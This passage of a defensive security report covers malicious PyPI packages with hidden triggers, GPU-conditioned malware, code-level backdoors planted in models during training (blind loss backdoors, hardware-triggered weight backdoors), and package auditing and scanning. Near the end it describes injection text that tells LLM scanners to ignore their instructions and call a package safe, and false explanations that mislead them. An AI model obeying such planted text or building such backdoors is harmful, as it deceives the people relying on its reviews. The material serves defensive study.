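The label is also narrower than its name suggests. Ryan and colleagues define it as restricting execution to specific operating systems, which would exclude a check for a date or another package. A separate label, with 217 instances, covers code that collects details about the machine, some of which attackers use to recognise sandboxes. Another, with 29 instances, covers encrypted code but doesn't distinguish keys written in the package from keys computed from the environment where the code runs. In the study's example of encrypted code, the key is next to the encrypted text.

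Both studies also cover only malware that somebody caught, a bias that a larger sample would not remove. Ryan and colleagues aimed for a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin applies only to their registry of 9,536 caught packages. Suppose attackers published 1,000 malicious packages, 200 of them with well-hidden conditions, and defenders caught 90% of the ordinary packages but only 30% of the hidden ones. The registry would then hold 720 ordinary packages and 60 with hidden conditions. Even a perfectly random sample of it would give an estimate of about 8% for the share with hidden conditions, when the true figure was 20%.

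Any dataset also misses attacks that were under way but undetected when it was compiled. The packages in Ohm's collection had been public for an average of 209 days before anyone reported them, and one had been public for 1,216 days. Attacks with the best-hidden activation conditions are likely to be among the last to appear in a dataset.

The bias is probably much smaller for tests written in plain code, since a scanner can read them, and a check for Windows may even make a package look more suspicious. These counts are most likely to miss conditions that only a trial run could reveal and payloads that nobody can decrypt without information from the victim's environment.

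## Conditions tied to GPUs and to particular models

An attacker can use the conditions described so far in almost any kind of software. In machine-learning code, the malicious code can also check whether the machine has a GPU or which model the program is training or running. Either check can look much like the legitimate code around it.

### GPU checks in honest code

Many PyTorch programs contain a line like this one near the top:

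```
device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
```

Machine-learning code commonly picks the GPU if there is one and the CPU if not. Libraries also check which GPU a machine has, because newer chips support number formats and fast routines that older ones lack. Branching on the model is just as common. The transformers library, for example, reads the `model_type` entry in a model's configuration file to decide which code to load.

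An auditor can therefore learn little from a GPU check alone. It would be odd enough to investigate in tickbar, leaf-sorter's progress-bar package, but Mossnet, the training framework, might look up the GPU's name in fifty places. The auditor has to read the code that each check controls. Legitimate branches usually choose a device, a number format or a faster routine, and some start a compiler to build code for the GPU they find. A branch that contacts an unfamiliar server or decrypts a block of data needs an explanation.

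Checking for a GPU also helps attackers because their code would stay inactive on many test machines. GitHub's standard hosted machines, which run the CI jobs of many open-source projects, have no GPU, although paying customers can rent ones that do. Some services that scan new PyPI releases only read the code, so they don't need a GPU. Other companies also run the packages, but it isn't publicly known whether their machines have GPUs.

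A log from a real attack gives some idea of the difference a GPU test could make. In December 2024 an attacker released four malicious versions of ultralytics, an image-recognition package. Version 8.3.45 sent each machine's environment variables to a public logging service. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) examined the logged variables in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. The service kept only the first 100 requests from Linux machines, which arrived within 43 seconds and came from about 50 runs. Of those runs, 44 were GitHub CI jobs, four were on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and two were in Google Colab notebooks with a GPU.

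If the malware had required a GPU, it would probably have stayed inactive in at least 44 of the 50 runs. Automated jobs tend to fetch a new release sooner than people do, so they may have made up a smaller share over a whole day.

### GPUGate

The best-known malware with a GPU condition was a fake installer, not a package dependency. *GPUGate Malware*, by the security company Arctic Wolf, describes a campaign the company found in August 2025, in which attackers imitated the installer for GitHub Desktop, a program for managing code. The attackers bought Google advertisements that led to a page on GitHub itself. GitHub lets visitors view any saved version of a repository, and the attackers had made a version whose download links pointed to their own site. The page still showed the genuine project's name and number of stars.

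The malware contained an encrypted payload and a small encrypted program for the GPU. This program used OpenCL, a standard for running code on graphics chips and other processors. The decryption had four steps:

1. The malware looked for a GPU that it could use through OpenCL, and stopped if it found none.
2. It decrypted the small program and ran it on the GPU, supplying the GPU's name as input.
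3. The program counted the characters in the name. It returned the correct key if there were ten or more, and a false key if there were fewer.
4. The malware used the returned key to decrypt the payload.

Arctic Wolf explains the length test as a way to exclude virtual machines, which often have short, generic device names. Its example is "VMware SVGA", but that name has eleven characters and would pass the test in the code the company published. Requiring a working GPU was probably the bigger obstacle for sandboxes.

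The GPU took part in the decryption, but the key didn't depend on the hardware, so the payload was not environment-keyed. The small program contained both the correct key and the false one, and the attackers had encrypted that program with only a one-byte key. An analyst could therefore recover the payload without a GPU.

A key computed from a GPU's model name would not be much stronger, since an analyst could try every model on sale. One computed from a single card's unique identifier would be far harder to guess, but no known malware has used such a key.

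The campaign reached IT workers in Western Europe. Arctic Wolf believes the attackers wanted access to companies' networks to steal credentials or install ransomware. It also suggests that the GPU test may have selected developers, gamers or cryptocurrency miners. That seems doubtful, because the graphics chips in ordinary laptops also support OpenCL and have long names. The test would separate real computers from sandboxes but would not single out training servers.

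Zscaler's *CoffeeLoader* describes earlier Windows malware, from about September 2024, whose outer layer used OpenCL to do part of the decryption on the GPU. This step didn't require a particular GPU. It only combined the data with a key stored in the malware, so an analyst can repeat the calculation on any processor.

### Packages that came close

No public report appears to describe a Python package whose malicious code activated only on a GPU machine or only for one model architecture. Advisories often summarise malware in a few lines, so such a case could exist but be hard to find.

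The closest recorded case is the first pair of malicious ultralytics releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. They downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner when a program created a YOLO model, the type of image-recognition model the package is known for. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) lists the same trigger. A test that only installed and imported either release would not have started the miner.

This resulted from where the attacker put the code, which tested only the operating system and the type of processor, not the model. Because of a mistake in how the attacker combined these tests, the Linux branch would also have run on most Windows machines, where a Linux miner doesn't work. The miner didn't stay hidden for long, because Google banned some Colab users for suspected abuse and they reported the problem.

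Other malicious packages have had names that suggest GPU software. OSV's *MAL-2026-11425* (2026) covers nvtorch-oot-nightly, which contacted a server when installed. OSV's *MAL-2026-10617* (2026) covers cosmos-cuda, which sent out the user's name, the machine's name and the current folder when built or imported. Neither entry mentions a GPU test. The packages' high version numbers, 99999.0.1 and 9999.0.0, suggest dependency confusion.

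In 2021 Sonatype, a company that tracks malicious packages, found several on PyPI, including maratlib and mllearnlib, with almost 5,000 downloads in total. These packages fetched a program that mines cryptocurrency on GPUs. The miner was useless without a GPU, but the published script does not check for one.

Attackers who broke into machine-learning systems by another route did test for GPUs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attacks on Ray, a framework that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Some users had left Ray's control page open to the internet, so anyone could submit jobs. The attackers' code counted the processors and GPUs in each cluster and installed a GPU cryptocurrency miner only where it would work. They particularly wanted Nvidia A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. On one cluster, the miner used 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's control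 page showed 0% GPU use.

These attackers tested for GPUs so they could make money from the ones they found. A credential thief has little reason to run this test because it would exclude most CI jobs, but an attacker who wants the model itself would lose far fewer targets.

### Tampering with training code

Someone who can change training code can damage a model without stealing anything. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued, alleging deliberate sabotage through code changes (Insurance Journal, 2024). The case concerns an insider rather than a package, and these reports don't establish that the allegation is true.

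Researchers have shown how a change to library code could plant a backdoor in a model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a certain mark in a photograph. Earlier methods required the attacker to alter the training data or the finished model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model.

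Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Suppose that an attacker had altered the loss calculation in mossnet. For each batch of leaf photographs, the code would first calculate the ordinary loss. It would then copy some of the photographs, add a small mark, label the copies "oak" whatever they showed, and calculate a second loss for them. Mossnet would return a weighted sum of the two:

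```
loss = a × (ordinary loss) + b × (backdoor loss)
```

The rest of the training code would reduce this number as usual, and the model would learn both tasks. It would still recognise unmarked leaves, so a normal accuracy test would show nothing wrong.

The attacker has to choose a and b without knowing the data or the model. If b is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if b is too large, the model becomes less accurate on its ordinary task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code solves this by choosing the values during training. It calculates how each loss would change the weights, then picks positive values of a and b that add up to 1 and make the combined change as small as possible. This keeps either task from overwhelming the other.

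They tested the attack on several tasks:

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, existing model trained further | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
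| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the film-review attack in a modified copy of the transformers library. The trigger is the director's name, which any reviewer might mention, so the attacker wouldn't have to supply it.

Choosing a and b automatically raised ordinary accuracy on the two-digit task from 94.5% with fixed values to 96.0%, according to the published figures, which is less than the gain of at least three percentage points claimed in the paper's text. With fixed, equal values, the model still learned both hidden calculations with at least 93% accuracy, so a cruder attack might work nearly as well.

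The attack code also had an activation condition when the object-recognition model was trained from scratch. It did nothing until the loss fell below 2. A model guessing evenly among the task's 1,000 categories has a loss of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). According to the paper, this threshold delayed the attack until after the second planned cut in the learning rate, which came after 60 of the run's 90 passes through the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the delay to save computing time, but it would also defeat a quick test that trains a model for a few steps.

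The code can also check whether a model uses batch normalisation, a common technique that adjusts values using averages over each batch. If it does, the code changes only some of the images in a batch, because giving every image the same label could disrupt those averages. This check changes how the attack works but doesn't determine whether it runs.

The altered code was readable Python, so a reviewer could have found it, but the automated tests of the time were less likely to. In three popular PyTorch projects, including transformers, the tests checked the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained) but not its value. The extra calculations took more time and memory, which a team could notice only if it knew how much its training normally used.

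Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded three kinds of defence that look for backdoors in a model or try to suppress them during training. They proposed a defence based on the computational graph, PyTorch's record of the operations that produced a loss. The backdoor requires the model to process extra images, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would check and sign a correct graph, and the training program would compare its own graph with the signed one at every step.

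This defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss calculation, but a malicious package could also replace the function that compares the graphs. The check would be useful against a bad change to one file and much less useful against a dependency written to evade it.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to stealing data in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, several organisations keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. In this attack, the server supplies training code with a few extra lines that train a hidden second model. The hidden model shares weights with the first and memorises the private images, which the server then recovers from the updates. One attack recovered nearly 512 small images, or nearly 64 larger ones. Gong and colleagues name PyPI as a possible route for such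 code, although their attacker controls the server.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack placed in the code that defines a language model. The code searches the user's private training text for random-looking secrets, such as keys, and makes the model memorise them. The attacker doesn't need to know the secrets in advance. Such code can arrive with a downloaded model when a program sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

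*DiffusionHijack* (2026) tampers with the random-number generator that produces the noise from which diffusion models make images. The weights are unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the tampering and further training would not remove it. An auditor would have to examine the software.

### Why GPUs give different results

A model can also behave differently on two GPUs even if no code checks which GPU it is running on. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

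GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, and different GPU models group the numbers differently. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, illustrate this with a 100 by 100 grid of numbers, each equal to 0.01. Their squares add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

Such differences are normally harmless, but they make training code harder to test. An auditor who runs the same model on two machines can't treat every mismatch as a sign of tampering. The comparison has to allow for small differences, so a small deliberate change could go undetected.

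### Hardware-triggered backdoors

Möller and colleagues used these differences as a trigger. They altered a model's weights so that its answer for a chosen image depended on the GPU it ran on. A team might then test that image on its development machine and get the correct answer, while its production servers, using a different GPU, got the wrong one.

The method first adjusts the weights until the model's two highest-scoring answers for the chosen image are almost tied. It then makes many slightly different copies of the model, either by reordering calculations in mathematically equivalent ways or by flipping five bits in the weights. It runs the copies on both GPUs, looking for one that gives a different answer on each because of rounding differences. The researchers repeated the two steps up to six times and discarded copies that lost more than 5% of the original performance.

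The paper reports tests of three image-recognition models (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five Nvidia set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 in a mode that divides it among several users, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. The tests included 100 attempts for each pair of set-ups. The paper reports success rates above 94% for every pair except the A100's two modes on ResNet, which gave identical results and so left no difference to exploit. However, the vision transformer's averages were 94% to 98% at the standard precision, with enough variation that some pairs were probably slightly below 94%. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

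The attack changes the model's answer only for images that the attacker chose in advance. Its success rate fell as the attacker targeted more images in one model, staying above 50% for up to four images, and the attack became ineffective with more. Making one GPU give a different answer from all the others worked in at least 90% of attempts for most combinations, but in only 64% to 69% for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs.

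Möller and colleagues also tested four defences:

- **Adding noise to the image:** Small changes left the backdoor working, but larger ones quickly disabled it.
- **Changing the batch size:** The effect ranged from almost none to complete removal, depending on the model and the GPUs.
- **Using lower precision for some calculations:** The backdoor still worked in about 25% of cases for the vision transformer, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet.
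- **Training the model further:** One step on 256 clean images left about 6% of the backdoors working in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet and none in EfficientNet. After three steps, fewer than 1% worked in any model.

Further training worked best, and one step takes very little compute. Looking for the layer where two GPUs produce different results would be less reliable. When the researchers changed only the first layer of the vision transformer, the attack worked about as well as before, even on pairs of GPUs that computed that layer identically.

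This attack alters weights and leaves package code unchanged, so an auditor could read every dependency and miss it. A dependency could do the same, but it would have to change the weights when the program loads or saves them. For a popular public model, the attacker could prepare the changes beforehand, but the package would have to contain or download them, and the changes would work only on that exact version of the model. For a private model, the attacker would need a copy, or the malicious code would have to repeat the search on the victim's machines with access to both kinds of GPU.

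An attacker who controls a dependency can more easily have the package look up the GPU's name and change the model's answer directly. This would work for any number of images and wouldn't rely on rounding. However, a reviewer could find that code, whereas the altered weights contain no readable check for the GPU.

### Evidence for each condition

Recorded attacks have used a wide range of conditions, but there is much less evidence for conditions that depend on a specific GPU or model.

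| Condition | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Recorded in an attack | durabletask, on PyPI |
| A particular machine | Recorded in an attack | PyPI packages that looked for a secret file on Macs |
| Date | Recorded in an attack | Michelangelo, a virus of the early 1990s that damaged disks on 6 March |
| Build or production setting | Recorded in an attack | SleeperGem, on RubyGems |
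| Another package or project | Recorded in an attack | DevGating, on PyPI; event-stream, on npm |
| Signs of a sandbox | Recorded in an attack | Processor count in durabletask's second program |
| Contents of the user's data | Recorded in an attack | mathmain, on npm |
| Presence of any GPU | Recorded in an attack, but not in a package | GPUGate, a fake installer; miners on open Ray clusters |
| Creation of a certain kind of model | Recorded in an attack, through the placement of the code | ultralytics, on PyPI |
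| Stage of training | Shown in research | Loss threshold used by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| A particular GPU, through altered weights | Shown in research | Möller and colleagues |
| A particular GPU, tested in package code | Only supposed | None known |
| Model architecture, tested to decide whether a payload runs | Only supposed | None known |
| Decryption key computed from one GPU's identifier | Only supposed | None known |

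## Reading and scanning package code

An auditor can find code that tests for a particular GPU without having that GPU, because the test is usually in the package's files. The most efficient order is to compare the released file with its public source, read what has changed since the last trusted version, and then scan everything else automatically.

### Comparing a release with its source

Pip installs the file on PyPI, not the code in the project's repository, and attackers have often changed only the file. For tickbar, leaf-sorter's progress-bar package, an auditor could compare the two like this:

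```
python -m pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all: tickbar==0.9.4
unzip -q tickbar-0.9.4-py3-none-any.whl -d released
git clone --depth 1 --branch v0.9.4 REPOSITORY_ADDRESS source
diff -r source/tickbar released/tickbar
```

None of these commands runs tickbar's code. The last one compares only the package's own folder, so the auditor also has to list everything else in `released`, where a startup hook would be.

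Some differences between a wheel and its source code are normal. Build tools add a `.dist-info` folder, and some write the version number into a small file. Native extensions usually exist only in the wheel, because the publisher compiled them. Any other difference needs an explanation. Many projects publish separate wheels for Linux, Windows and Mac, and an attacker could alter just one of them, so the auditor should check the file that the training servers install.

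Sometimes the repository has no version matching the package. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. Willison (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that neither version had a GitHub release, and neither did the malicious LiteLLM versions published a week earlier. Some legitimate projects never create GitHub releases, so a missing one is suspicious only if the project normally has them.

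A package whose code matches its public source can still be malicious, and so can a signed package. Endor Labs' *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware* describes a signed PyPI release, made through a hijacked maintainer account, whose malicious code ran on import.

### Reading the changes

To check an update, the auditor unpacks the old and new releases and runs `diff -r` on the two folders. This is safer than reading the commits between them, which omit anything added during the build or upload.

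The comparison has to include the package's metadata. Datadog Security Labs found that the source code of the malicious axios 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which no axios code imported. npm installed it anyway and ran its malicious install script. An auditor who sees a new dependency should read that package in full.

According to TrendAI's *axios npm package compromised*, the attacker published a clean version of plain-crypto-js 18 hours before the malicious one so the package would not look new. Automated scanners flagged the malicious version within six minutes, 16 minutes before the first malicious axios release. npm removed the axios releases about three hours later. During those three hours, a team that checked new dependencies against recent malware reports could have refused the update.

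Comparing versions works only if the old version was safe. If tickbar 0.9.3 already contained inactive malicious code, a comparison with 0.9.4 would not show it. A small change can also activate older code, so when a new line opens an existing file or calls an existing function, the reviewer has to read that file or function too.

### What to look for

Five signs deserve attention in both the changes and the older code. All of them have honest uses.

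| Sign | Example from an attack | Common honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs at startup or on import | The `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Registering plug-ins on import |
| Decoding followed by execution | The encrypted payload in ethereim | Decoding images or templates, without executing them |
| An environment check that guards an unrelated action | The Linux check before durabletask's download | Choosing a file path or a faster routine |
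| A data file that the program loads as code | The `default.config` file in mailreader | Loading older saved models |
| A compiled file with no published source | The program in the malicious torchtriton | Some hardware makers' libraries |

The malicious part of a package can be very short. In the 370 malicious packages that Ryan and colleagues labelled, 7.1% of the lines were malicious, and each harmful piece averaged about two lines. The most common of their 47 kinds of indicator was code that hides error messages, which appeared 384 times. Careless programmers also hide errors, so this is weak evidence of malice unless the code inside the error handler does something unexpected.

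A text search for words such as `exec`, `eval`, `b64decode` and `pickle` is a quick first check, but an attacker can evade it. Python lets a program assemble a function's name from fragments and then look up the function by that name, so the full name of a dangerous function may never appear in the file.

The search should cover every file. Ryan and colleagues found most of the harmful statements in `setup.py`, but a later study of PyPI uploads found malicious code spread more widely. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 92 malicious packages its detector caught, 35 had the malicious code in `setup.py`, 19 in `__init__.py` and 38 in other source files.

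### How long reading takes

Ryan and colleagues needed 75 to 120 minutes to label one malicious package. A project using torch and Hugging Face's libraries installs about 60 packages. At that pace, reading them all would take one person 75 to 120 hours, or two to three working weeks.

Large packages would take much longer. The labelled packages averaged about 245 lines of code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 288 lines but a mean of 134,148 for 9,127 harmless packages. At the same pace per line, labelling one package of the mean size would take roughly 700 to 1,100 hours. Looking for malicious code is quicker than labelling every harmful statement, but few teams would have time to read all of torch or sympy.

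Reading only the changes in each release takes far less time. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 packages used by a multinational software company and counted 1,596 releases in 37 days. At that rate, 60 packages would have about 164 releases in the same period. If the changes in each took ten minutes to read, the total would be 27 hours, compared with 205 to 328 hours for reading every release in full. Ten minutes is an assumption, and the changes in a major release could take days to read.

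A team with a lockfile can reduce the work further by updating once a month and reading one combined set of changes for each package. If each set still takes ten minutes to read, 60 packages take about ten hours a month.

### How automatic detectors work

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of malicious packages it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

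The simplest detectors use hand-written rules. Datadog's GuardDog, for example, looks for suspicious downloads and for code that starts other programs. Harmless packages do these things too. On the test packages in *CHASE*, GuardDog found 85% of the malicious packages but also flagged 206 of the 2,500 harmless ones, some of which had only started a compiler or downloaded an ordinary file.

MalGuard instead learns from examples. Gao, Sun and colleagues (*MALGUARD*, 2025) mapped which functions call which others in known malicious packages, ranked the functions by how well connected they were, and used a language model to identify which of the top ones attackers could misuse. They then trained a conventional machine-learning classifier to recognise malicious packages from their use of these functions. Over five weeks, MalGuard found 113 previously unknown malicious packages among 64,348 uploads,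 and PyPI removed 109 of them.

Such classifiers need regular retraining. In an experiment that preceded MalGuard, a classifier trained on packages from 2021 and 2022 found 80% of the malicious packages from those years but only 53% of those from 2024.

Attackers can also rewrite their code to fool a classifier. Montaruli and colleagues encoded the web addresses and commands in known malware, renamed functions and added useless code, without changing what the malware did. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless packages, their best classifier's recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training it on rewritten examples, called adversarial training, raised recall on rewritten packages to 87%.

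The gain on real uploads was much smaller. Over 80 days, the adversarially trained detector found 246 malicious releases and the ordinary one found 242. These disguises appeared in only about a quarter of the malicious packages that either detector found.

PyGuard, presented in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examines the order of a program's actions. The researchers ran four existing scanners on 18,137 packages and collected the malicious code and the harmless code that had caused false alarms. A language model described each piece of code as a sequence of actions, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to a server. The researchers then extracted 304 patterns that separated malicious sequences from harmless ones. If new code matches a decisive pattern, PyGuard classifies it immediately. Otherwise, a language model compares the code with similar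 examples.

On a separate test set of 4,757 packages, about half of them malicious, PyGuard raised 2 false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages. The patterns helped most with disguised code. When Guo and colleagues obfuscated both malicious and harmless packages, GPT-4.1 alone flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless ones, while PyGuard flagged 25.

CHASE uses one language model to plan the analysis and give tasks to two others, which look up web addresses and decode hidden text. They use ordinary programs for the decoding, because language models make mistakes when they copy long random strings. On its first run, CHASE flagged 492 of 500 malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished analyzing. The median analysis took four and a half minutes.

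CHASE reads only `setup.py`, `__init__.py` and the files that `__init__.py` imports. As tested, it would not have opened the `.pth` files that carried the LiteLLM 1.82.8 and agent-framework attacks. A team using a similar tool should make sure it reads every file in the wheel.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the studies tested different packages. GuardDog's recall was 94% in PyGuard's main test, 85% in CHASE's and 7% in Montaruli's, which limited false alarms to 1%.

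### Language models without extra tools

The 2026 evaluation by Ryan, Khalil and colleagues tested 13 language models with five prompt styles. The detection test used one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

The models usually caught at least half of the malware, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the alarms were false. Small changes in the set-up could change the results greatly. With the same prompt, Qwen-3 Coder scored 0 at one randomness setting and 1 at another. Because there were only ten malicious files, each miss also lowered recall by ten percentage points.

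In a second test, the models had to name the harmful behaviour in all 370 labelled malicious packages. They missed 77% of the conditional triggers, which in this dataset are operating-system checks. A model can therefore flag a package correctly and still miss the condition, so an auditor who needs to know which machines were at risk should read the surrounding code.

These results probably understate what the best models can now do, since none of the 13 was a leading model in late 2026. The harmless packages were unusually short, at no more than 260 lines each, and the researchers found that longer malicious packages were harder to analyse.

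Some models may also have seen the test malware during training. *MalTotal* (2026) checked its own detector for this problem using 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, and the results differed only slightly from those on older packages.

### False alarms among real uploads

Most releases on PyPI are harmless, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues ran their adversarially trained detector on 91,949 releases uploaded over 37 days. Set to flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless releases, it found 92 malicious releases and raised 81 false alarms. By the paper's figures, that is 2.48 malicious releases and 2.18 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that were right was:

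```
92 / (92 + 81) = 53%
```

Only 216 of the releases, about one in 426, were known to be malicious. If half had been malicious, 99.8% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct at the same error rates. High precision in a balanced test like PyGuard's is therefore weak evidence of high precision on PyPI. CHASE wrongly flagged only 0.08% of the harmless packages in its test, but at that rate it would have raised about 74 false alarms among these releases.

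Making the detector more sensitive finds more malware but adds false alarms much faster:

| Limit on false alarms | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work, and they ended an earlier scanning project because it raised too many false alarms. The 0.1% setting suits them, but it missed 124 of the 216 known malicious releases.

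A company can use a more sensitive setting because it has fewer packages to check. Montaruli and colleagues applied the 10% setting to the 1,596 releases of the multinational's packages. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day. At the same rate per package, a project with 60 packages would get about five in that period, which one person could easily investigate.

No attack on the company's packages occurred during the test, so the test could not measure a detection rate for them. At the same setting, the detector found 91% of the malicious releases across PyPI, but many of those were probably new packages created to carry malware. A few malicious lines in a large, established library may be harder to spot.

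### Code that scanners miss

Scanners can handle a plain condition, and an encrypted payload if the package contains the key. *CHASE* gives the example of ethereim, a malicious package that checked for Windows, then decrypted a payload with a key stored next to it and ran the payload.

CHASE's developers found this type of encryption in about 40% of malicious packages, and CHASE has a tool for it. If a payload's decryption key comes from the target machine's environment, a scanner can flag only the decryption step.

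Splitting an attack between packages is more effective at evading scanners. Eight of the 19 malicious packages that PyGuard missed in its main test contained no malicious code themselves but imported a dependency that did. Scanning every package in the dependency tree would help catch these. In DevGating, each package looked harmless alone, so the auditor also has to trace which files one package passes to another.

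Another six of the missed packages installed code from remote repositories when they ran, and the last five hid their payloads in non-Python files. A scanner can still flag the line that downloads or opens such code, but it can't determine what the code does without obtaining it.

Native extensions are the largest gap for machine-learning projects, because these detectors mainly read source code. On Linux, the `strings` command prints the readable text in a compiled file, and `readelf -d` lists the file's declared library dependencies. Comparing the output with the previous release's may reveal a new web address or library, though an attacker can encrypt the text. If the source is public, a team can instead build the extension from it on an isolated machine. This avoids malicious code that was added only to the published binary, but not malicious code in the source.

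Rule-based scanners can also contribute little when attackers compromise a real package. In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of malicious releases of LiteLLM, ultralytics, durabletask and ctx, and ran them. Every verdict was based on what the code did when it ran, rather than on the scans. Preflight's policy let only the most serious scanner findings decide a verdict, so the scanners may still have flagged less serious problems.

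### Language models reviewing updates

Companies already use language models to review large numbers of package updates. After the Trivy attack, Desimone, of the security company Elastic, built a system that monitors the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. It compares each new release with the previous one and asks a language model whether the changes are malicious. Datadog began with a similar check on proposed code changes, then extended it to whole packages and gave the model tools to investigate further.

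Large files are a weak point for scanners that use language models. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of scanner with three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 512 large files from npm packages. The scanners analysed 69% to 86% of the files, depending on the scanner and model, and often failed on the rest because a file was too long for the model. Attackers can exploit this limit. In June 2026, an attacker hid malicious code in ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package, as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5 MB file.

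CASHEWS decodes hidden code, keeps the parts that could lead to a dangerous action, and shortens long strings and names. This raised coverage to at least 98.8% and cut the share of malicious files that the scanners missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. CASHEWS works only on JavaScript. For Python as well as JavaScript, the auditor should record any skipped file as unchecked.

Attackers can also write text for the model to read. The crude method is a comment telling the model to ignore its instructions and call the package safe. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly refuse such commands, and cites a 2025 malware sample whose embedded command failed.

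ALIBI tests a subtler method, in which text inside a compiled program describes the program as a legitimate security tool and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious functions. The model analyzing the program follows its instructions and reasons clearly but reaches the wrong conclusion because it treats the false explanation as true. In August, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Amazon's warning that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

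An auditor can make it harder for an attacker to mislead a model by removing comments and documentation from Python code before giving it to the model. The model should list what the code reads, runs and sends, with line numbers, before giving a verdict. If it reports that the tickbar package reads environment variables and contacts a server, a person should check those lines, even if the package's explanation is convincing.

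## Running packages under the conditions that matter

Reading a package may not reveal what an encrypted or downloaded payload does. An auditor can sometimes find out through dynamic analysis, which means running the package in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and recording its behaviour. This works only if the payload runs during the test.

### What a sandbox records

In a full test, the auditor installs the package, imports it and calls its functions as a real program would. Monitoring software records the files the package opens, the programs it starts and the network addresses it contacts. On Linux, much of this software uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Python code has to go through the kernel to open a file or a connection, so disguising the code doesn't hide these actions. If tickbar, leaf-sorter's progress-bar package,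 reads an SSH key when imported, the auditor can reject it without understanding how its code does this.

Many sandboxes run only some of a package's code. SafeDep's *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* describes one that runs only the install command. The sandbox in Snyk's *Phony PyPi package imitates known developer* installs and imports the package but doesn't call its functions, because Snyk had found that most malicious packages act early. Snyk's sandbox would probably have missed the cryptocurrency miner in ultralytics, which started only when a program created a model.

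### DySec and its dataset

*DySec*, from Queensland University of Technology, is the largest published test of this kind on PyPI packages. The researchers installed 14,271 packages, 7,127 of them malicious, on 16 Raspberry Pi 4 computers. They chose harmless packages whose names resembled those of the malicious ones. For each package, eBPF tools recorded 120 seconds of activity during and just after installation. The researchers reduced each recording to 36 measurements, such as how often the package opened files in certain folders, and trained classifiers on them.

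The best classifier correctly labeled 95.99% of the 2,141 test packages, missing 52 malicious packages and wrongly flagging 34 harmless ones. Sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, gave 94.6% accuracy on their own. Network connections alone gave 83.7%, so an auditor should record more than network traffic.

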